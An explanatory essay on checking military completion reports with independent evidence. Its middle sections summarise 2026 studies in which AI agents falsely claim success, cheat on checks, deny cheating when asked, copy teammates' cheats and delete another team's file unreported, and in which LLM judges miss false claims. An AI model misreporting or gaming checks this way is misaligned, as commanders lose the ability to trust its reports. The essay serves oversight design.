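# Confirming real-world effects with several independent sources before accepting that a mission is complete

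## What a completion report says and what confirmation adds

A completion report is a statement by a person, a unit or an AI agent that it has done an assigned task. Armed forces depend on such reports. A battery commander reports that the guns have fired, a driver that the load is at the clinic, and a liaison officer that every unit in the area knows an aid convoy's route. Other people then act on these reports by sending troops forward or letting the convoy leave. Confirmation means using sources other than the reporter to find out whether the task had the effect the commander wanted. The US military has a written method for doing this after an attack, which is older than the language models that now help its staffs plan attacks.

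### Four meanings of "mission complete"

Suppose a commander wants to cut the electricity to a building from which the enemy directs its air defences. The building gets its power from a transformer in a fenced yard 300 metres away, so the plan is to bomb the transformer. Later, a "mission complete" message arrives. The sender could mean any of four things.

A completion report may mean only that headquarters transmitted the order and the squadron's computer acknowledged receipt. A message log proves this, but it would look the same if the aircraft had never left the ground.

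The sender of a completion report may mean that the crew flew to the place and released a bomb on the coordinates in the order. The aircraft's records and the crew's account are good evidence of the release but poor evidence of what happened on the ground, because fuzes fail, guidance drifts, and a planner may have entered the wrong coordinates.

"Complete" can also refer to the immediate physical result, a wrecked transformer. Someone has to look at the yard once the smoke has cleared to confirm that.

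The commander, though, wanted the effect, the change in the world that the task was meant to produce. Here that was a building without electricity. Destroying the transformer does not guarantee this, because the building may have a diesel generator in the basement or a second cable from another part of the grid, and the lights may be back on within a minute. The building can also go dark while the transformer is undamaged, if the bomb misses it and cuts the cable beside it. A photograph of the transformer therefore can't establish whether the building has power, so someone has to check the building itself.

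The chain could go on, so whoever sets the task has to choose where it stops. For example, if the air defence crews leave the dark building and keep operating from a truck, the commander has the blackout but still faces the air defences.

The same four steps apply to a delivery of insulin. A dispatcher sends the order, a driver makes the trip, the boxes reach the clinic, and patients there get insulin that still works. The steps also apply to a deconfliction measure, which protects friendly forces, aid workers or protected sites from being attacked by mistake. Headquarters orders a liaison officer to pass on a convoy's route, the officer sends the coordinates, the restriction appears on the displays of the crews who might fire there, and those crews hold their fire as the convoy passes.

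Most people and programs that report completion see only the early part of the chain of events. A pilot sees the bomb leave and perhaps a flash. An AI agent that passes an order to another program often gets back a short code for "accepted", and it may report the task as complete on that basis. A false success is a completion report made when the intended end state does not exist. It can happen without anyone lying, and AI agents produce false successes often enough that researchers have measured the rate.

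A strike can also go to plan and still be a failure. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a US cruise missile struck a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary finding by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. If the missile hit the point its planners had chosen, the records of the order, the launch and the impact would all have indicated success. More evidence about the missile would not have exposed the error, because the planners were wrong about the building.

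### Combat assessment

The US military calls its evaluation of an attack combat assessment, which has four components. Battle damage assessment estimates what the attack did to the target, from physical damage through loss of function to the effect on the wider system. Analysts make this estimate in phases, with a stated level of confidence. Collateral damage assessment covers harm to people and objects that were not the target. Munitions effectiveness assessment checks how the weapons performed, and the reattack recommendation is advice on whether to strike again. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out a five-day course in which officers learn all this. One lesson deals with electric power, and in a two-hour exercise students assess an attack on a power station, first for physical damage and then for lost function.

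The course follows Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction 3162, *Methodology for Combat Assessment*. The syllabus doesn't give an edition, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's online library, *Instructions*, lists 3162.02A, dated 16 July 2021, under that number, so the 2021 text is still the basis of what students learn in 2026. None of the lesson descriptions mentions AI.

### AI in targeting and assessment

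The main AI-enabled platform for US targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Maven puts data from many sources on one map, and Central Command's version used 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these targets, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. The user then watches the strike's effects through sensor feeds on the same screen.

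The Maven Smart System is widely used. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, meaning a permanent line in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

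Its use for finding targets and planning strikes is also well documented. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, but now went from identifying a target to a course of action to the strike in one system. He was speaking at Palantir's own conference, which is a reason to be cautious about his praise, but there is little reason to doubt that the system is used this way.

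The public record is thinner on damage review. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists post-strike assessment among the targeting tasks for which Maven has tools. Many of these tools are AI-enabled, though the degree of automation varies by task. The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, reports that after a strike AI processes pictures, radar, heat signatures and spectroscopy together and produces a list of possible conclusions, which helps staff revise the list of next targets. Klare writes that the system can review damage assessment reports and produce new target lists within minutes, but names no source, so this is best read as a claim. It is reasonable to believe from these accounts that AI takes part in US damage assessment, but none of the three gives an error rate,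 and it is impossible to judge from public sources how well the AI performs.

Officials and researchers mostly offer figures on speed and volume. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages satellite imagery, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures all measure action, and a count of targets struck doesn't show how many of the strikes had the effect the commander wanted.

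Speed does not bring accuracy either. Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm. Some of the military officials in the *Journal*'s report worry about overreliance on AI, which people in the services describe with the phrase "The computer said to do this." Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former Navy officer, told the *Journal* that the safeguards against overreliance were "underinvested in".

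When staff use the same platform to choose a target and to judge the strike, an error in its database can mislead them twice. If the map shows a school as part of a base, staff could target the school, and an analyst who then checks the damage against the same map will wrongly conclude that the strike hit part of the base.

### Models, contracts and agents

The language model inside Maven has been Claude, made by Anthropic, the first of the leading AI developers to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American describes Claude as a tool that summarises information for the department and "can't pull a trigger", while Klare credits Maven and Claude together with drawing up target lists and ranking them by strategic importance. Both descriptions can be true, but a ranked target list is much closer to a strike than the word "summary" suggests.

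It is uncertain which model does this work now. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In March a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that the service's version of Maven would not use Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). As of 11 September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet in late October Toh and Mullins (2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*) still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, citing press reports that it was relying more on OpenAI and struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

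OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, all have agreements to supply classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but that portal is a separate service, so this is not evidence of whether either will run inside Maven.

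When the model supplier changes, an error rate that testers measured with the old model does not apply to the new one, and neither does a rule based on trust in the old model. Anyone deciding whether to believe a completion report can still use evidence from outside the model.

Agents are the newest development. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a network of them in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. These agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project,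 describes its scope more broadly, as development and experimentation "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Other offices are building their own agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official said that many teams were starting to deploy agents and that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, also recalled in the article a business whose agent had wiped a live database. He said the danger lay in a confident agent without a logbook or a human "who owns the call". Agents may be easier to introduce for deliveries than for strikes. According to RUSI, the US Defense Logistics Agency already counts more than 200 uses of AI, and marking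 a shipment as received is the kind of clerical step that offices like to automate.

No public source shows an agent that declares a strike, a delivery or a deconfliction measure complete and has others act on its report without a human check. Officers already train in combat assessment procedures for attacks by human units, but a rule for agents' reports is still only a proposal. Such a rule is easier to write before agents arrive than after staffs depend on them. Whoever writes the rule must decide what evidence a completion report needs before others act on it, and how long that evidence is worth waiting for, since the enemy may be starting a generator while analysts wait for an image.

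## How often AI agents report success that did not happen

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent's completion reports are true when they control its whole environment, because they can compare each report with the state of a database or the position of an object on a table. False reports were common in several experiments published in 2026. In some of them, agents reported success on most of the tasks they failed.

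### Customer-service agents

The largest of these comparisons uses tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent plays a customer-service clerk. Another program plays a customer with a request, such as a refund or a different flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to change a database. At the end, the test software checks whether the database matches what a correct clerk would have left. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 of these runs from eight model families and examined the 1,730 that failed.

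Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases like "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and phrases like "I'm unable to" counted as admissions of failure. A human reader who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The agent claimed success in 616 failures (36%) and admitted failure in 44%. The rest were unclear. In one case, the agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of it.

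The rate of false success claims varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, although the latter writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that the model mostly explained why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The kind of task mattered even more. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, false successes made up 45% and 48% of failures. In telecom tasks, where the customer could also check the state of the system, false successes made up 3% of failures.

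The comparison doesn't establish that a second party who can check the result cuts false reports by a factor of fifteen. Telecom is the only tau2-bench domain with such a party. It has just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in more than the customer's access. Telecom agents help people fix their devices, while airline and retail agents change bookings and orders. It may be easier to notice that a phone still has no signal than that a refund never went through. To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to keep the tasks the same and change only whether the customer can check the result. Advani seems right to treat the link as a hypothesis.

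Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate someone's email, payment and shopping apps. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a usable status, the agent reported "success" in 75.8%. Often it had read a lot of data, changed nothing and reported that it was done. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far behind current ones, so the percentage is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

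In AppWorld, two of the four agent designs also wrote "success" whenever they finished, 2,602 times in all, and never wrote "fail". This has little to do with the age of the models. Advani left both designs out of the count because a status field that always reads "success" shows only that the program has stopped. A headquarters that buys an agent should find out whether the agent's software can report failure.

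### Robot agents with cameras

Newer models also make false reports, even when they have pictures of the result. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading coding agents on controlling robot arms, mostly in simulation. The agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, had tasks such as setting a table or inserting a graphics card into a computer. After each reply that moved an arm, the agent received new camera images, and it decided for itself when the task was done. A separate program judged the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent did not see its verdict.

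Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failures, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again.

In one episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that a pendulum would knock them onto a bell. Its final message described a chain of four upright dominoes but added that one blue domino had fallen over. The fallen domino broke the chain, so the report included evidence that the task had failed. An agent can complete every action without producing the intended effect, and when Bai and colleagues also tried automatic checks on each grasp and placement, the share of failures that ended in a claim of success fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

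### Tasks that cannot be done

In both of those tests the agent could have succeeded, but *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that were impossible as written, for example because a file was missing or a download did not work. Many agents guessed an answer or used another source without disclosing it, when an honest agent would have reported the obstacle.

Xu and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen3-8B falsely reported completion in 74% of runs under a neutral prompt. The rate rose to 81% when the prompt pressed it not to give up and fell to 33% when the prompt asked it to report its limitations. For Gemma3-12B, another small model, asking for limitations lowered the rate from 58% to 38%, and pressing it not to give up made no difference. An agent's instructions should therefore explicitly ask it to report failures, which is easy to do, but this isn't enough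 to rely on because about a third of the runs still ended in a false report. These models are also much weaker than the ones Bai and colleagues tested, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the best agents.

### Language models as judges

A common safeguard is to have a second language model read the agent's transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts. The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions a correct agent would take, did not help.

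The judges seem to have relied on tone. They rated transcripts with confident closing language as more complete regardless of the outcome, and they were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. Staff who used such judges to decide which reports to check would therefore end up checking the honest ones. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

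A simple statistical classifier that counts words and phrases did much better. When Advani flagged the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell from about 0.83 to below 0.7 when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks without new training examples. The classifier could help staff decide which reports to check first, but they would still need to check them.

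Two other results are more favorable to judges. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, judges scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on a similar measure. These judges also received the agent's starting and output files, which may explain part of the gap. A missing file is also probably easier to spot in a transcript than a missing refund.

Bai and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra judge whether each task had succeeded, using only the task instructions and the last camera images the agent received before declaring success. It detected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's, while accepting at least 95% of the true ones. Codex also runs on GPT-6 Astra, so the same model often detected failures in a fresh check that it had missed while doing the task.

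The two studies don't prove that pictures are better evidence than transcripts, because the judge in the robot study was much newer than Advani's, and Bai and colleagues left out seven of the 30 tasks, six of them because the final images don't show the outcome clearly. But the results are consistent with the expectation that a judge does better with a record of the result than with the agent's account of its work. Even with the images, the judge missed between a fifth and a third of the false claims on tasks where failure should have been visible.

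### Cheating and honest error

The domino report looks like an honest mistake. Agents also produce false reports by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. If the check on a delivery is a status field, an agent can set the field to "received" without checking where the truck is.

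The officer can't tell from the report's wording whether the agent made an honest error or has learned to satisfy the check. Xu and colleagues refuse to infer intent from the record of a run, and describe only a mismatch between report and work. But the remedy depends on the cause. A second look may be enough to correct an honest error, as the fallen domino shows. An agent that has learned to satisfy the check will satisfy it again, so the evidence has to come from something the agent can't alter.

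Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary work scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A change of model supplier at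 the Pentagon could raise or lower the cheating rate by a large factor.

An agent can cheat and still do what the order literally asked, so these rates don't measure false reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent in the Gray Swan test that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report this. Checking the disk would have confirmed the agent's report, because the space was free. Advani cites a related finding by Cao and colleagues, who reviewed runs that an earlier version of the customer-service test had graded as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs broke procedure, in some cases because the agent made up communications. An agent that falsely claimed to have called an artillery battery about a convoy's route would be dangerous even if the battery happened not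 to fire that day.

### How cheating spreads

Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task properly. Of the agents that worked alone, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

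The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the teammate's influence, because the agents in teams were also told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was enough to make many of them cheat. A later experiment that held the instructions constant still found a large effect, with 44% of agents cheating when they saw no cheats and 96% when they saw one accepted cheat. An acceptance rule that tells agents exactly which check they must pass can therefore encourage them to aim at passing the check rather than at completing the task.

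Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. A reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped much more before anyone had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

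Some models resisted, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The experiments were also limited, since every task was a programming problem with one bad test and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

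Still, this could happen in a headquarters. Suppose ten agents notify ten units of a no-fire area and record their work in a shared log. One agent writes "notified" when its message is only queued, and the system accepts the entry. If the other nine copy it, the log will show ten completed notifications that share the same error, and these should not count as ten independent sources.

### How often a claim is true

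To judge how likely a report of success is to be true, an officer needs to know both how often the agent succeeds and how often it claims success after failing. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 50 and reports every success. If it also claims success in 45% of its 50 failures, it makes 22.5 false claims on average, so 50 of its 72.5 claims, or 69%, are true.

In general, if *s* is the agent's success rate and *f* is the share of its failures that it reports as successes, then

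share of claims that are true = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

On tau2-bench, the agents succeeded 8,146 times and made 616 false claims of success. If they reported every success, about 93% of their claims were true, or 89% if the unclear messages also count as claims.

The assumption holds up well in the robot study, because the percentages that Bai and colleagues published are consistent with each other only if both agents reported practically all their successes. The table shows the results of the same arithmetic on the published counts and rates. The AppWorld row includes only runs that ended with a status, from the two agent designs that could report failure.

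| Test | Success rate | Failures reported as success | Claims of success that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecom (Advani) | 89% | 3% | 99.6% |
| tau2-bench, airline and retail (Advani) | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Robot tasks, Codex (Bai and colleagues) | 72% | 71% | 78% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Code (Bai and colleagues) | 70% | 82% | 74% |
| AppWorld, older models (Advani) | 24% | 76% | 29% |

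The difference between the success rate and the last column is how much an agent's claim of success should raise an observer's confidence. An observer who knows Claude Code's record should give it a 70% chance of having done a robot task before it reports anything, and a 74% chance after it claims success. The claim therefore provides almost no evidence, even though it is true about three times out of four. In airline and retail tasks, a claim adds about ten percentage points. An agent's good record can make its reports look more informative than they are, which becomes dangerous when the tasks get harder.

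Agents' reports of failure are much more reliable than their reports of success, and staff can usually believe them. All 454 AppWorld runs that ended in "fail" had in fact failed, and in the robot study, episodes without a claim of success were almost always failures.

### From office and robot tasks to military ones

None of these studies includes a military task. The customer-service results are probably closest to deliveries and deconfliction measures, where an agent would also change records, send messages and then tell someone that the job is done. Strikes are less like the tasks studied. The robot agents had cameras pointed at the objects they were moving, while an agent that passes on a strike order may receive only an acknowledgement, so its reports would tend to be less reliable than those in the robot study.

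False success reports may also be less common outside these experiments, because researchers choose tasks difficult enough to make agents fail, and some of the tasks here were impossible by design. A military agent that does one routine job could succeed far more often. But nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive the agent, whereas an enemy may put out decoys or hide damage.

The success rate may also drop sharply outside simulation. On five tasks tested by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code succeeded 80% of the time in simulation but 39% of the time on a real robot arm. They don't report how often it falsely claimed success on the real arm. If it still did so in 82% of its failures, only about 44% of its success claims would be true.

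It would therefore be wrong to apply 93%, 74% or any other figure from these tests to a military agent. The formula still applies if a staff measures the two inputs for its own agent and tasks. The staff could do this by logging every completion report, selecting some at random for independent confirmation, and recording the results, although this is a proposal and not current practice. The selection would have to be random because confirming only the reports that seemed doubtful, or only those about targets that were easy to photograph, would give the wrong rate. The staff would also have to start a new log whenever the model changed.

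## Deciding before the mission what would show that it worked

To measure how often its agent's reports are true, a staff has to know what would make each report true. A report of a refund is true if the database records the refund. For a strike, someone has to write down what would make the report true, and the best time is before the action, when nobody has a result to defend.

US forces already do this for operations in general. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center writes manuals for all the US services. Under its *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2026), staffs start planning how to assess an operation when they start planning the operation itself. If nobody can assess an intended outcome, the center considers that a strong sign that subordinate units will struggle to plan for it. For example, an order to "degrade the enemy's command network"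 is too vague to help either the pilot who has to carry it out or the analyst who has to assess the result.

### Who writes the test

In ALSSA's procedure, planners set the tasks and objectives, and a small group called the assessment cell works closely with them to develop the plan for checking those tasks and objectives. The separation should be stricter when an AI agent will report the result. Someone other than the agent should write the test, and the agent should be unable to edit it. This proposal is not current practice.

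An agent that writes its test for success after acting can pick whatever evidence it already has, such as an acknowledgement from another program. Making it write the test beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that has misread its instructions will put the same misreading into the test. If it thinks the task is to send a strike order, it will write a test that passes once the order is sent.

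ALSSA warns that when commands use assessments to win support for an operation, assessors face pressure to present the results in a particular way. If the commander signs the threshold for success before the strike, it is harder to lower it quietly afterward.

It is less clear how much of the test the agent should see. An agent that knows how it will be checked may aim only at passing the check, as in Vaid's experiments, but it has to know the goal to pursue it. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent the intended effect but not where and when sensors will measure it. Secrecy matters less when the evidence is footage of a dark building from a drone that the agent doesn't control.

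### Performance and effectiveness

A measure of performance indicates whether a unit carried out its task properly. A measure of effectiveness indicates whether the world changed as the commander wanted, so it needs observations from before and after the action.

An agent can satisfy every measure of performance and still fail. It could send the right order to strike the transformer, and the bomb could hit on time, but the diesel generator in the basement could still keep the lights on.

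A mission can also succeed when damage reports suggest it failed. Masterson, a US Air Force officer, describes a case from the 1991 Gulf War in *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness*. An American ground commander saw a superior enemy force massing against his troops and asked for air support to prevent it from engaging them. Only B-52 bombers with unguided bombs could arrive in time. Later images showed craters across the desert but no destroyed vehicles. Damage analysts reported "no apparent damage", and the weapons review found that the bombs were the wrong kind. But the enemy had retreated without engaging, so the mission counted as a success.

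That verdict depended on the wording of the request. If the commander had asked for destroyed tanks, the same flight would have been a failure. Masterson gives no source for the story, and the enemy may have had other reasons to retreat, but the story still shows why the wording has to be settled before the mission.

A staff needs both measures to decide what to do next. If the bomb hit the transformer and the lights stayed on, the planners were wrong about how the building gets its power, and a second bomb on the same spot would be a waste. If the bomb missed and the lights stayed on, another attempt might work. If the bomb missed and the lights went out, a grid fault may have caused the outage, and engineers could repair it at any moment. ALSSA describes an operations plan as a set of causal hypotheses and tells assessors not to assume that a friendly action alone caused an outcome.

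### One generator or three

US combat assessment doctrine uses the example of a generator to distinguish physical damage from functional damage, which is the loss of a target's ability to serve its purpose. If a building gets all its electricity from one generator, an attack that destroys the generator also cuts power to the building.

Now suppose the building also has two backup generators in unknown places. The attack and the photograph of the wreck are the same, but the analyst should judge the functional damage light because the backups can take over.

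The two judgements differ only because of what the analyst knew about the building. An analyst who didn't know about the backups would report a blackout from the photograph, and so would an AI agent given only the order and the photograph. A completion test should therefore list every known source of power, and someone has to compile that list before the strike.

"Light" is also partly a forecast, because the backups may be broken or out of fuel. Nobody can photograph them without knowing where they are, so someone has to check whether they work by looking for signs of electricity at the building.

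### From indicators to collection requests

Doctrine defines battle damage indicators as measurable signs of damage or change, which may appear far from the target. Suppose the target is a power station that supplies an enemy headquarters several kilometres away. After a successful attack, the lights at the headquarters may go out and its backup generators may start. Local news may report outages, and repair crews may turn up at the station.

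These signs are evidence of different things. A backup generator running at the headquarters suggests that the station has stopped supplying it, which supports the claim of damage, but also that the headquarters still has electricity, which counts against the claim of a blackout. News of outages shows that some customers have lost power, though not necessarily the headquarters. Repair crews suggest real damage, and their progress gives an idea of how long the damage will last. If no crews come, the station may be unharmed or beyond repair.

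An indicator is useful only if someone is assigned to look for it. ALSSA wants each indicator defined, and its collection planned, precisely enough that different observers would record it in the same way. The manual quotes Adam Shilling of the Center for Army Analysis, who points out that assessors must ask specific questions of the junior soldiers who collect much of this information, because those soldiers lack the assessors' view of the whole organisation. For example, a drone crew told only to "watch the headquarters" might spend an hour filming the front gate.

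A collection request turns the indicator into a question for a particular sensor or person, with a place, a time window and a deadline. US staffs call the deadline the "latest time information is of value". Suppose that aircraft will attack the power station at 01:00. By 03:00 a commander must decide whether to launch a ground attack that relies on the headquarters having no power. At 18:00, planners will choose the next night's targets. The requests might look like this:

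| Question | Place | Time window | Who or what looks | Latest useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the lights on? | Headquarters buildings and guard posts | 01:15–02:30 | Drone with a night camera | 02:45 |
| Is a backup generator running? | Headquarters yard, vents and parked trucks | 01:15–02:30 | Second drone with a heat camera | 02:45 |
| Do local media report outages? | Towns that the station supplies | 01:00–16:00 | Analyst who reads the local language | 17:00 |
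| Is anyone repairing the station? | Switchyard and access road | 08:00–16:00 | Reconnaissance aircraft | 17:00 |

How late evidence can arrive and still be useful depends on the decision it informs. News reports and signs of repair work will probably come too late for the ground attack, but they can help planners decide whether to strike the station again. Each collection window closes before the decision deadline so that someone has time to interpret what the sensor recorded.

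How old an answer can be and still be useful depends on the level of command. An undated military briefing, *Commander's Intelligence Requirements*, suggests that a 24-hour-old answer may be good enough for a theatre of war, while a 15-minute-old answer may be too old for a battalion. These are rules of thumb, but when the limits differ this much, "as soon as possible" is a poor deadline. Masterson argues that an 80% answer on time is better than a 99% answer too late.

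Masterson also describes a strike on an SA-10 anti-aircraft missile site that is supposed to open a route for the next group of aircraft, which is waiting to learn whether the strike worked. The staff could wait for the crew's reports, an observer on the ground, intercepted signals and images, but collecting and interpreting all of these takes time. The crew's report is the fastest, and if sensors are already overhead, their images and signals can add to it. The commander can then quickly order another strike or let the next group through, but only if planners arranged this in advance.

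There may not be enough drones. Requests from assessors compete with those from intelligence officers, so ALSSA has a working group recommend which should come first. Planners then brief the commander on any information that nobody will collect, as an additional risk. If an agent ran the task, the commander would know before the strike whether anyone could check the agent's report in time. If not, the commander could postpone the strike or change the ground attack so that it no longer depends on a blackout.

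### A written test for an agent's task

The test below is a proposal, and its times and thresholds are invented for illustration. An AI agent sends a squadron the commander's approved order for the power station, tracks the mission and reports when it is complete.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | An assessment officer writes the test, and the commander signs it before the agent sends the order. The agent cannot edit it. |
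| Intended effect | The headquarters has no mains or generator power from 01:15 to 05:00. |
| Measure of performance | The squadron drops the type of bomb in the order on the coordinates in the order between 00:55 and 01:05. |
| Measure of effectiveness | The number of lights on and the number of generators running at the headquarters. |
| Baseline | Both counts at the same hours on the two previous nights and again at 00:30; a list of known generators; a count of lights in a nearby village with a different power supply. |
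| Evidence of success by 02:45 | Two drone passes at least 30 minutes apart find no lights and no running generator at the headquarters, while the village is still lit. |
| Disproof | On either pass, a light from the baseline is on or a generator is running, even if the power station is in ruins. |
| Unknown | Smoke blocks the view, a drone misses its window, or the headquarters or the village was already dark at 00:30. |
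| Latest useful time | 02:45, for the decision at 03:00. |
| Changes | The agent reports any change of target, weapon or time before the strike, and the officer revises the requests. |

The village is included as a check for coincidence. If it also goes dark, the cause may be a wider grid failure or a curfew, and the assessment officer should not attribute the blackout to the strike.

It is easier to show that the mission failed than that it worked. One running generator shows that the headquarters has power, but dark windows are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the staff may be working behind blackout curtains. Batteries could also keep the radios going for a while. If the commander needs the radios to be silent, the test should require silence and include a request to listen for them. Someone should also keep watching after 02:45, since a crew may need two hours to start an old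 generator.

The test uses lights and generators because an observer can count them. An agent might instead combine several signs into a score and report that the task is "87% complete". ALSSA is sceptical of such indexes and advises that a number is questionable if the assessor can't tell the commander its unit of measure.

### What makes later confirmation impossible

Better sensors after a strike cannot fix some problems, such as a vague goal. Before the ground offensive of 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf wanted air power to degrade Iraqi armour by at least 50%. According to Masterson, on 23 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Central Command estimated that 39% of Iraqi tanks were out of action, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 16% and the CIA 12%. Experts after the war estimated 48%.

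Masterson partly blames the agencies for confusing the damage estimate with the wider assessment, but the goal was also less precise than it looks. The postwar figure is just short of the goal if "armour" means tanks, but much further short if it includes armoured personnel carriers, because the same experts estimated that 30% of those were out of action. A percentage is hard to check without an agreed list of vehicles and a rule for when a vehicle counts as lost.

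A test also has to state which direction of change is good. ALSSA gives the example of a unit that counts tips from local people about the enemy. More tips may mean that trust is growing, while fewer may mean either that trust has been lost or that fewer enemies are left to report, in which case contacts with the enemy should also fall. ALSSA sensibly uses this example to argue for reading indicators together, but an analyst who chooses the second indicator only after seeing the numbers could make either trend look like success.

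If the headquarters turns off its lights at midnight every night, a dark building at 01:30 is no evidence of a power cut. A baseline that wasn't recorded before the mission is often impossible to replace afterwards. Old satellite images may show whether a roof already had a hole in it, but they probably won't show which lamps were on half an hour before the attack.

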